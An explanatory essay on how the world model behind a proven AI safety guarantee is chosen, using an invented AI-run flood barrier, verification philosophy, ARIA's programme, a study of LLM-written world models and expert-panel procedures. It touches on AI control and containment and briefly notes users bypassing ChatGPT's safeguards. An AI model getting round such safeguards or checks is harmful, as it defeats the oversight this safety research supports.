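# Choosing the world model behind a proven AI safety guarantee

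## What a safety proof says about the real world

A formal safety guarantee for an AI system is a mathematical proof that the chance of some specified harm stays below a stated limit. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass strict safety certification, and some researchers think powerful AI systems should face a standard at least as high. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this line of work and gave it a general definition.

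The case for safety proofs starts with the limits of testing. Testers can find a failure, but they cannot show that none remains. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Even a long clean record is reliable evidence only while conditions stay the same. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without trouble, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test. But people could start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

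### The three components

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an alternative with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the world responds to the AI system's actions. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves or checks that the system meets the specification under the world model. In the cases relevant here, the result is a *risk bound*, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm under a stated world model.

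Under this definition, the specification should express the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. It does not need to describe the whole world, and it may be anything from a simulator trained on data to a description derived from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a guarantee to rest on a single model, a set of models, or a probability distribution over models.

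In an invented example, an AI system runs a tidal flood barrier at the mouth of an estuary and decides when to close the gates. The specification allows at most a 1% chance of a flood in 20 years. The world model has to describe tides, storm surges, the rising sea and the gates themselves. Without it, a verifier could establish only how the system's outputs relate to its inputs, for instance that it always orders the gates shut when a gauge reads above a certain height. That would not establish the chance of a flood, which also depends on how the water and the gates behave.

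In the formal version of the definition, a policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns what may happen next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number, ψ(π, *m*). The system qualifies if the number falls in a permissible range. For the barrier, ψ(π, *m*) can be the probability of a flood within 20 years, and the permissible range is 0 to 0.01.

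The function's only arguments are the policy and the model, not the estuary itself. Two teams that use the same policy with different models can reach different bounds without either making a mistake.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A world model has to represent what its builders do not know, and ignorance comes in two forms. Someone who draws a card from a well-shuffled ordinary pack does not know which card will come up, but does know that the chance of a heart is one in four. Someone who draws from a pack of unknown make-up, which may hold no hearts at all or nothing else, has only a list of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty Bayesian, since it lets people state probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. The second kind is Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight. (A strict Bayesian would object that one can always settle on some probability,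 even for the strange pack. The objection is fair, but two people may then settle on very different ones, with no evidence to choose between them.)

The barrier faces both. A long record of tide-gauge readings gives a reasonable basis for estimating the probability of a storm surge of a given height. No comparable record exists for the collapse of a large ice sheet in a warming climate, and specialists who agree about surges may disagree about how likely a collapse is.

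A world model with only Bayesian uncertainty returns one probability distribution over what happens next, while one with Knightian uncertainty returns a set of distributions without ranking them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the Knightian treatment for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. The modeller defines a class of ways a person might act, and the verifier must show that the specification holds for each. If the class is very broad, the verifier may be unable to prove any guarantee, because some behaviour in the class always leads to harm.

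The same system can pass under one treatment of rival world models and fail under the other. If each model has a probability, an improbable model that predicts serious harm may barely change the total risk. If the models have no probabilities and the specification must hold for all of them, that model alone can invalidate the guarantee. The definition of guaranteed safe AI permits either treatment and leaves the choice to whoever builds the guarantee.

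### From the model to the world

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the moon, which had risen. The people who assessed the threat judged an attack very unlikely, partly because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York, and the United States launched no weapons. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that proving the system's programs correct would not have removed the danger. The designers had not thought of the moon, so their model left it out, and a proof based on that model could not have corrected the omission.

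Smith pictures a model sitting between a computer and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to the model people use to describe it, but Smith finds no theory of how that model relates to the world. The model and the world will always differ, because a model is useful only if it ignores most things. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal miss a cyclist whose bike has too little iron to trigger them. A proof of correctness covers only the relation between the program and the model. The same is true of a risk bound, which is derived from the model without testing it against the world.

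The philosopher James Fetzer drew a harsher conclusion in *Program Verification* (1988), writing that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs will do "is not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures that people can prove things about by deduction, from programs running on machines, which cause physical events. He argued that people can know about those events only through experience, and so only with uncertainty. Fetzer was arguing against the view of the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had called programming "an exact science" in which pure deduction from a program's text could, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running it.

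The article provoked outrage. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, critics protested that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), reports one of the more substantive replies, by Bevier, Smith and Young. They argued that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function, but that if one describes a machine down to its circuits, the remaining gap is too small to matter. They saw verification as a physical science that makes highly accurate predictions. Barwise saw this as a retreat from Hoare's position, and thought it gave up something important too quickly. People already learn a great deal about physical things from mathematics, and he saw no reason why program verification should not be a branch of applied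 mathematics like any other.

Barwise thought that people on the verification side tended to confuse a model with the thing it models, an error he called the Fallacy of Identification. Mathematicians make this error harmlessly while they look for a proof, but once they have one, they have to remember that the theorem is about the model. The theorem can still justify a belief about the world if there is good evidence that the model fits. For computers, that evidence is unusually good, because people built the machines and understand how they work.

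Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that Fetzer's point is a problem only for someone who would give up testing altogether. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions all have proofs, still test the code assumed correct in those proofs, the timing, how the kernel works with other software, and whether the proven behaviour is what anyone wanted. Researchers who looked for bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler for the language C, found them in the parts without proofs. Fetzer's argument is logically correct, but for ordinary software it has mattered less than he supposed.

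A flood barrier is a harder case because its safety depends on ice sheets, which no engineer designed. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Their argument rests on the difference between closed and open systems. Pure mathematics is closed because people decide what its symbols mean, and no outside fact can overturn a proof. A model of groundwater or climate is open because it needs input values that people have measured in only a few places, often at a much smaller scale than the model uses, and the measurements themselves depend on further assumptions.

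Even if such a model matches the observations, concluding that it is true would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a false model can match them too. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel each other out. The match is even weaker evidence when the model has been adjusted until it fits, which is the usual practice. Observations can only *confirm* a model to some degree, meaning that they raise the probability that it is true.

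Oreskes and colleagues cite some evidence that this problem arises in practice. In one review of five studies that checked the forecasts of supposedly validated groundwater models, none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Some modellers had misconceived the system, and others had failed to foresee a change in it. Five old studies are a small sample, and they are weak evidence of how well a present-day model of an estuary would do. But they do show that a model can fit the past well and still forecast badly, which should worry anyone certifying a barrier for 20 years.

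A risk bound is still possible despite these limits. Oreskes and colleagues accept that the closed mathematical parts of a model are open to proof, and a verifier in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues works only on such a part. The danger is in inferring "the system is safe" from "the system meets the specification under this model". Oreskes and colleagues wanted modellers to drop the word "verified" because it makes that inference easy. They cite Fetzer and suspect that the same limits apply to many models in artificial intelligence.

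### The reply: every strategy has assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. Part of their answer is that a world model should include uncertainty about itself, which they express in a simple formula. If a specification covers *n* steps and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The value of ε has to come from outside the proof. For the barrier, if each year is a step and ε is 0.1%, the formula gives 0.999 to the power of 20, or about 0.98. Even if the proof showed that floods never happen in the model, there could still be a 2% chance of a flood in the real world, twice what the specification allows.

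They also argue that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This seems the weakest part of the reply. It shows at most that an accurate model could exist, perhaps in a form no human can read, but a guarantee needs a model that people can inspect. The argument also has little bearing on ice sheets, which may be hard for anyone to predict.

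Their best point is that the objection applies to any strategy for making AI safe, since every strategy rests on beliefs about the world that may be false. A world model makes those beliefs explicit. Engineers who trust a million miles of safe driving are also assuming something about other drivers, but they have not written it down. Once a developer has to state the assumptions behind a guarantee, a regulator or a member of the public can challenge them. Oreskes and colleagues ask for much the same when they say the modeller must show how far a model corresponds to the world and where it stops doing so.

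This is a convincing argument for preferring proofs to tests, but the moon over Thule illustrates its limit. Writing down a model exposes the assumptions its builders made knowingly. It does much less to expose what they never considered, including errors common to all the available models. Dalrymple and colleagues would add monitoring while the system runs, with a trustworthy backup to take over when observations stop fitting the model. That should help the barrier if the sea starts to rise faster than predicted, but it helps less if the flood is the first observation that contradicts the model.

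Choosing which assumptions to accept has become more pressing as AI makes proofs easier to produce. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), proposed that teams of humans audit world models because the models would serve as the "root of trust" for a system's certification. It also advised early projects to avoid problems whose main difficulty was a lack of scientific consensus. By November 2025 the programme had changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) said that rapid AI progress had made an early impact more urgent, and that results come faster in information technology than in the control of physical systems.

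The current plan, which Ammann describes in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), starts with cybersecurity, where models tend to fit well. Ammann observes that as proving scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Climate and epidemic models are still listed as later applications, but Ammann expects that verification there may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, and even a false model can be consistent.

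### Three models of one barrier

The flood barrier is the kind of problem Dalrymple advised early projects to avoid. Suppose the scientists consulted have produced three world models, which differ on how fast ice sheets can collapse and so on how high the sea may rise within 20 years. The verifier proves a risk bound for the same AI system under each model.

| World model | Proven bound on the chance of a flood in 20 years | Within the 1% limit? |
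|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | Yes |
| B | 0.6% | Yes |
| C | 5% | No |

All three proofs are correct. They are consistent with one another because each is about a different model. The 5% is the lowest upper bound the verifier could prove under C, not a forecast, and a better proof might lower it. For now, though, the guarantee holds under A and B but fails under C.

Models A and B agree with each other and disagree with the third, but they share much of their code, so their agreement may be due as much to that code as to how ice behaves. Checking the proofs again will not show which model is right, and the barrier has to open before anyone can find out from the ice itself, so someone must decide which model to rely on.

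## Finding the parts of the model that are in dispute

Scientists who disagree about a world model usually agree about most of it. The teams behind models A, B and C may all use the same tide tables and the same drawings of the gates. Some of their disagreements may make no difference, because the AI system stays within the limit whoever is right. It is worth finding out which disputes affect the verdict before choosing between whole models.

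### Replacing one component at a time

A *component-replacement test* can show which disputed parts of the world model affect the guarantee. An analyst divides the model into components, such as tides, storm surges, ice sheets and gates, and looks for the strongest alternative to each. The analyst then swaps in one alternative at a time, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and runs the verifier again. If the verdict stays the same, the parties can keep disagreeing about that component. If it changes, they have to resolve the disagreement. Engineers do something similar with single numbers and call it sensitivity analysis.

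"Strongest" here means best supported by evidence, not most alarming. For any guarantee, an analyst who searches long enough can find a model that breaks it. If several rival models have serious support, the analyst should try each one.

For the flood barrier, the test might start from model A and give these results:

| Component replaced in model A | Proven bound on the chance of a flood in 20 years | Within the 1% limit? |
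|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | Yes |
| Tides | 0.2% | Yes |
| Storm surges | 0.5% | Yes |
| Gates | 0.4% | Yes |
| Ice sheets, as in model B | 0.6% | Yes |
| Ice sheets, as in model C | 5% | No |

Certifying this barrier requires settling the dispute between model C and the other two models about the ice, but not the dispute among specialists about storm surges, which may last for years. These results hold only for this AI system and this limit. If the specification allowed a 0.45% chance of a flood, the surge dispute would matter too, and a new version of the AI that closed the gates later would need new proofs.

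Replacing components one at a time can miss disputes that matter only in combination. The rival surge model and the rival gate model each look harmless in the table, but replacing both could raise the bound to, say, 1.3%, because larger surges might put the gates under loads at which the rival gate model predicts many more failures. Ten disputed components with one rival each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Checking them all would have been impractical when people wrote proofs by hand, but it is becoming realistic as AI takes over the search for proofs.

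A changed verdict also needs checking, because the 5% under model C is only an upper limit. Before the parties argue about ice, the analyst should try to prove a tighter limit, or show by simulation that floods under model C are too frequent.

The test also needs components that can be replaced separately, but some components affect each other. For example, a higher sea changes how tides travel up an estuary, so an analyst who replaces the ice component may have to adjust the tides as well. In his original plan for the ARIA programme, Dalrymple asked for a modelling language that would let separately built models fit together. In one of his examples, a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a power grid model. Ammann wants the programme's software to store models as structured objects instead of text. When two versions of a model clash, the software could then identify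 the constraint they violate, which would make a dispute easier to locate.

### Who is trusted at each level

How far an analyst can break a model into parts depends on how people built it. Dalrymple and colleagues sort the ways of building one into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Several levels use causal models, which describe what causes what and with what probability, so that people can ask what an action would lead to. The people or things one has to trust differ between levels.

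| Level | What serves as the world model | Whom or what one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; the assumptions are buried in the training data and the system's design | The developers and their data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | The simulator's training and tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned system that generates causal models, which people check against models of their own | The learning method, and the scientists whose models serve as the check |
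| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Physics, and measurements of the starting conditions |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nobody, as far as the world is concerned |

At Level 1, an analyst can replace the whole simulator and see whether the verdict changes, but cannot tell which assumption changed it. At Level 2, people can look up how much probability the learned system assigns to a model from the scientific literature, and if it assigns almost none to model C, they can ask why. The component-replacement test works best at Level 3, where experts have read every part of the model, and the choice of experts also matters most there.

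Level 4 would not end all disputes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physicists have good reason to trust their best theories completely in some domains. For example, the unsolved problem of quantum gravity appears to have no bearing on present AI systems. But deriving a model from physics would take an immense amount of computation, and the laws of physics do not determine the particular facts they apply to. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells are like, and two scientists could agree on every law that governs ice and still disagree about the state of one ice sheet. Level 5 avoids the problem by covering every possible world, but few useful promises hold in all of them. A promise that a barrier will keep the water out, for example, fails in a world where the sea rises ten metres overnight.

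Dalrymple and colleagues allow a developer to use different levels for different parts of a single system, such as a stricter level for its sensors than for its dealings with people. They note that engineers already write models by hand for the controllers of aircraft and self-driving cars, and they place such models at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high for self-driving cars, which share the road with human drivers. The barrier's gates could have a hand-built engineering model, while the ice sheets would need a causal model that experts have audited. The gates would then no longer be in dispute.

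### Making the dispute smaller

Once the test has found a dispute that matters, the parties may be able to narrow it before trying to resolve it. One way is to treat the disputed behaviour as Knightian uncertainty, so that the model gives no probabilities for it and the proof covers every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues call this *nondeterminism*, a term from computer science, and say it works for human behaviour and other very complex systems.

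For the barrier, the modeller could stop predicting the ice and allow any rise in sea level within a range. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a flood is at most 0.4% for every rise of up to 30 centimetres over the 20 years. The total chance of a flood is then at most 0.4% plus the chance that the sea rises by more than 30 centimetres. To meet the 1% limit, the parties need to agree only that the chance of such a rise is 0.6% or less. They don't need to agree on how ice sheets collapse, or on whether a rise of 10 centimetres is more likely than one of 20. They may still disagree about that one number, since the scientists behind model C could put the chance of a rise above 30 centimetres at 5%.

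The other way is to narrow the task. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training in the main corridor, the robot may discover a shortcut that its world model predicts is safe, although the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. If the verifier marks the shortcut as uncertified, the robot can keep to the corridor and nobody has to model the forklifts. Dalrymple and colleagues take the same approach to guarantees that rest on physics, where the specification also requires that the system never leave the conditions in which the theories are accurate.

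The barrier's operators could ask for a guarantee of five years instead of 20, and renew it as they learn more about the ice. They could also change which floods the guarantee covers. Dalrymple's plan was for early specifications to concentrate on harm that comes from within the system itself. One example limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Under such a rule, a flood that no controller could have prevented would not count against the AI, and most of the argument about ice would become irrelevant.

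The comparison has to be chosen with care, though. If "doing nothing" means leaving the gates open, every flood would have happened anyway, and an AI that never closed the gates would pass. It makes more sense to count the floods that a competent human crew would have prevented. But a narrower guarantee like this is easier to agree on partly because it covers less. People living on the estuary would learn only that the AI is no worse than a crew, not how likely their homes are to flood, which is probably what they wanted to know.

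### Why software is easier

In software, narrowing the task can leave very little to dispute. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem, and Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern whether a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points, where testers feed a library unusual inputs, and hold for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux.

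The core of the world model in such a proof is the semantics of the machine, a formal account of what each instruction does to the processor and its memory. RISC-V is a processor design with an official public specification that chip makers are supposed to implement. If two teams disagree about an instruction, they can look it up in the specification, but nobody has written such a document for an ice sheet.

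Verifying compiled code leaves even fewer things to trust, because the proof no longer depends on the compiler being free of bugs (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Leip's team works on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more common in real use.

Some assumptions always remain. The Ethereum Foundation examined proofs about SP1, a virtual machine that runs RISC-V programs, and found that its developers had listed several. They assumed that the core of the proof checker and the code extraction were correct, and that they had translated the official specification faithfully. They also made less common assumptions, such as one about the consistency of memory. All of these concern things that people made and others can inspect. Some evidence also suggests that software models fit well in practice. Ammann cites a programme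 by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components, including seL4, held up under sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

Even so, software proofs are not complete. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that an AI formalising and checking a program by itself is very good at finding bugs but does not yet show that the code is correct. Both work for a verification company, so they have an interest in saying this, but the point follows from what a proof is.

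The component-replacement test is much harder to run on a model of an epidemic, because scientists may disagree about what affects what, as well as by how much. Ammann observes that fields such as epidemiology and climate science involve this kind of uncertainty about causal structure. A model of an epidemic has to include how people react to the disease and to the government's measures, since those reactions change how the disease spreads. One team may treat public caution as fixed, while another thinks it rises with the number of deaths. To test the second view, the analyst has to add a feedback between two components that the first model kept separate.

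### How ARIA chose its applications

Dalrymple had to decide which problems the ARIA programme should take on first. Since human-audited models were to be the "root of trust", it helped if the auditors could agree on them. Dalrymple looked for areas with a solid scientific consensus, where people could make detailed enough measurements and where small errors in the starting conditions would not swamp the predictions. Ideally, a problem would be hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts".

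Yet the same document lists infectious disease epidemiology, and climate and weather prediction, among the areas under exploration, "especially under various intervention scenarios". The list was provisional, and few specialists dispute the core of either field. But the effects of an intervention depend on how people react, which is where specialists agree least, and weather is famously sensitive to starting conditions. The consensus criterion is perhaps too blunt, because whether a field can supply a usable world model depends on whether any of its controversies would change the verdict, not on how many it has.

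The programme never got far enough to find out. In 2026 ARIA dropped its planned funding call for applications in software-controlled physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA's reasons were unrelated to disputes over models. Its programme page explains that the original aim was to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than open access through a chat interface. That aim depended on the possibility that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses would not become openly available, which rapid progress had ruled out. ARIA also judged that the need for guarantees was greatest and most urgent in cybersecurity. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become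 less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

Dalrymple had already stopped a separate plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. In the ARIA interview about that decision, Dalrymple expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon without the programme's help. ARIA's change of course is therefore not evidence that climate or epidemic models are too contentious to certify. But the new field happens to fit the original criteria better, because the parties have much less to disagree about.

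### World models written by AI

The component-replacement test would be slow if experts had to write every component and every rival by hand, but language models can help. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model writes a world model as a program, a verifier checks it and returns any errors, and the language model revises it. Such a loop can remove inconsistencies, but it doesn't establish that the program describes the right situation.

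Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues studied that question in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026). They gave five language models short descriptions of situations and asked each to write a formal world model, with the players, the possible states, the available actions and the probabilities of what happens next. They analysed 410 first attempts. The clearest results come from nine simple games, for which the researchers had written their own reference models. Of 135 attempts at the games, 134 passed mechanical checks, such as whether the model runs and whether its probabilities add up to one, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

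The researchers also scored how closely each model's structure agreed with the reference, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (a perfect match), and the average was 0.366. In the games, the language models usually erred by adding things. Claude Opus 5 passed the mechanical checks on all 27 attempts but matched the reference only once. In one bidding game, it added bids that the instructions had ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. In more open-ended situations, such as dividing scarce resources, most of the language models left things out instead.

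The models also differed in whether they included chance. Djaffal and colleagues compared 11 valid models of open-ended situations from Claude with 11 from GPT-5.6 Sol, and found random events in ten of Claude's but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This difference could be decisive for a risk bound, because a model in which the gates never jam at random will give a lower chance of a flood than one in which they sometimes do.

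Another part of the study used 14 situations that depend on local customs, with and without the name of the country. Naming the country lowered the structural agreement with the reference for four of the five language models. Qwen's fell the most, from 0.686 to 0.543. In one situation, an office robot receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, without evidence. For a setting in India, Llama's model let the robot go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. For a Native American setting in the United States, the same complaint led through a chain of 16 states. Such changes barely affected scores on an automated checklist of what each model should contain. Dalrymple warned in the plan that the structure of even a fully transparent model can encode bias in ways that are hard to notice, and this may be an example.

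This is only a possible case, because Djaffal and colleagues had not yet done their planned human annotation. Until people have judged which features each world model should contain, nobody can say whether the changes were unjustified. The evidence on countries is also thin. Each language model wrote only one world model per situation and condition. The researchers also estimated DeepSeek's scores for the condition without the country from the scores of the other four language models, so the drop was measured in three out of four.

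The results for the games are firmer, but low agreement does not always mean a bad model. The scoring penalises a world model for being more detailed than the reference, and when all five systems depart from the reference on the same game, the game's description may allow several reasonable readings. The researchers also switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning for the games, which may have made the results worse.

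A developer building a guarantee could make use of these disagreements by asking several language models to draft the barrier's world model and treating every difference between the drafts as a candidate for the component-replacement test. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure how the differences they found would affect a safety calculation, and many might not matter. If a difference did change the verdict, human experts would still have to decide which draft was right.

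## Deciding who chooses the models and the experts

Whoever chooses between models A, B and C in effect decides whether the AI may run the barrier. The developer has a system to sell, the scientists have reputations tied to their models, and the residents could lose their homes, so each group has reason to distrust a choice made by another. Full agreement is unlikely. A more realistic aim is a *legitimate choice*, which the people who bear the risk have reason to accept even if they would have chosen differently.

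### Conditions that conflict

People have more reason to accept a choice if the choosers understand the subject, have nothing to gain from the outcome and have heard the full range of serious views. People also need to see published reasons, be able to challenge them and, if the risk falls on them, have some say in the choice. It is hard to meet all six conditions at once, though few would object to any of them.

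Experts who are competent to judge the models often have a conflict of interest. Few people understand how ice sheets collapse, and many of them will have built or criticised one of the three models. A panel that excluded them would be independent but would lack expertise. The US National Academies (2025) included an appendix disclosing "unavoidable" conflicts of interest in their review for policymakers of the evidence on greenhouse gases. Disclosure lets readers take a conflict into account, although it does not remove it.

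A fair range of views is hard to define. If nine in ten ice specialists reject model C, a panel of ten that mirrors the profession has one member who supports it, while a panel that represents the three models equally has three or four. The two panels could reach different verdicts from the same evidence, in which case the choice of members would have determined the result.

Openness also has drawbacks. Scientists who deliberate in public may hesitate to voice a half-formed doubt or to change sides. The right to challenge needs a limit, or one determined opponent could keep the barrier out of service for years. Residents may also judge model C for reasons that have nothing to do with ice. Some may want the panel to reject it because it lowers the value of their houses, and others may want the panel to keep it because they never wanted an AI in charge. There is still a good argument for giving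 residents a say, and it starts from what counts as enough evidence.

### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in such a decision *inductive risk*.

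Suppose a regulator asks scientists whether model C is credible enough to count. If they dismiss it and it is right, the estuary may flood. If they keep it and it is wrong, the AI fails certification, and either a human crew that may do worse keeps operating the barrier or the public pays for higher walls. Measuring ice cannot settle how many unnecessary walls are worth building to avoid one flood. Ice specialists have no special authority on that question, and they usually have less at stake than the people who live behind the barrier.

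Scientists also make these judgements long before they reach a final verdict. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers three times between 1978 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours, because some of the slides were borderline. Calling doubtful tissue cancerous tends to overstate the danger, and calling it harmless tends to understate it. In Douglas's view, values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but they may never replace evidence.

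Eric Winsberg made a related argument in *Values and Uncertainties in the Predictions of Global Climate Models* (2012). Modellers with limited time and computing power have to decide what to get right first, for instance temperature before rainfall, and their priorities reflect what somebody thought important. These choices accumulate over decades in code that many people wrote, until nobody can say how they affected a particular result. The code that models A and B share may well contain such choices.

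Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to people who know the consequences of a mistake. The same hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different consequences, so no single standard of proof could suit them all. For the barrier, the scientists might put the probability of model C at 10% and leave the decision to the regulator.

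Rudner anticipated this reply. He thought that anyone who announces 10% has accepted the hypothesis that 10% is the right figure, and so must again have decided that the evidence was sufficient. Jeffrey's defenders can reply that a person can have a degree of belief without accepting any claim about it. That seems right for one scientist thinking alone, but it is less convincing for a committee that publishes a figure. The committee must first decide which data to trust and which models to run, and the choices that Douglas and Winsberg describe have already shaped both the data and the models.

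Gregor Betz offers a more careful version of the reply in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). If a precise probability would require a contestable choice, scientists can weaken the claim to a range, a bare possibility or an if-then statement, until it is beyond reasonable doubt. A risk bound is already an if-then statement, such as "if model A is right, the chance of a flood is at most 0.2%". That statement is as certain as a proof can make it, whatever anyone thinks about the cost of walls.

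A claim weak enough for everyone to accept may be too weak to use. All the scientists could agree that the bound lies between 0.2% and 5%, depending on the model, but the specification's limit of 1% falls inside that range, so somebody still has to decide whether the AI may run the barrier. Betz's advice is good for the scientists because it keeps them from presenting a decision about acceptable risk as a finding about ice. It also means that somebody else has to make that decision, and a good procedure should keep the two jobs as separate as it can.

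### The IPCC: hundreds of authors and line-by-line approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. For each report, the member governments agree on an outline. The IPCC then invites governments and observer organisations, which include research bodies, industry associations and environmental groups, to nominate authors. A bureau of scientists elected by the governments selects from the nominees. Under its rules, the bureau should seek a range of scientific views, regions and backgrounds, and a mix of new and returning authors. The 2021 volume on the physical science had 234 authors.

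Expert reviewers comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and anyone with relevant expertise may register as a reviewer. Governments join them in reviewing the second draft. Separate review editors check that the authors have dealt with every substantive comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments and replies. The 2021 volume drew more than 78,000 comments. Finally, government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters, which the governments accept as a whole without editing.

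Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the summary afterwards, but it gives every government a chance to remove something. In 2014 the delegates approving one summary removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. David Victor and two others who helped write that report describe the removal in *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (2014).

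Consensus can also exclude a disputed mechanism. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out future rapid changes in ice flow because the published research gave no agreed basis for estimating them. The report stated the omission, but a reader who took 59 centimetres as a ceiling would have missed it. The IPCC's 2021 report presented the disagreement better. It gave a likely range and added that, with very high emissions, a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out. An engineer choosing a model for the barrier would learn much more from the 2021 report than from the 2007 one.

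### SSHAC: advocates and judges

Engineers who study earthquake hazards at nuclear plants separate the experts' roles more sharply. In the 1980s two large studies of the eastern United States, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one by the Electric Power Research Institute, produced very different hazard estimates for the same sites. US government agencies and the power industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out how to improve such studies. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz and colleagues, 1997), attributed many of the problems more to how studies used their experts than to seismology.

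The procedure that grew out of the report gives each expert a defined role. A *resource expert* supplies data without taking sides. A *proponent* argues for a particular model. An *evaluator* must set aside any loyalty to a particular model and judge them all on their merits. One scientist may play different roles at different times, but must make clear which role they are playing.

The procedure has four levels of increasing effort, and important nuclear sites call for the upper two. At Level 3, the sponsor of the study appoints a team of evaluators and a separate panel of reviewers, who follow the work from the start. At the first workshop, the evaluators identify the issues that affect the hazard most and the data that bear on them. At the second, proponents present rival models and question one another while the evaluators listen. The evaluators then build their own model, which covers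 the defensible alternatives and gives each a weight. They present a draft and its consequences for the hazard for criticism at a third workshop. Afterward, they revise the draft and record why they kept or dropped each model, and the reviewers state in writing whether the technical work and the process were adequate.

The evaluators have to represent the "center, body, and range" of the defensible interpretations: the best-supported interpretation, the spread of reasonable ones around it, and the outermost ones that an informed specialist could still defend. The 1997 report describes these as the interpretations that the wider technical community would hold if its members carried out the study themselves. Later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refers to technically defensible interpretations, which puts more stress on the arguments and less on how many people believe them.

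For the flood barrier, the teams behind models A, B and C would all be proponents, not evaluators. If model C's account of the ice held up under questioning, the evaluators would have to include it even if most specialists doubted it. That seems a better way to treat an unpopular model than a majority vote or a summary that every party must approve.

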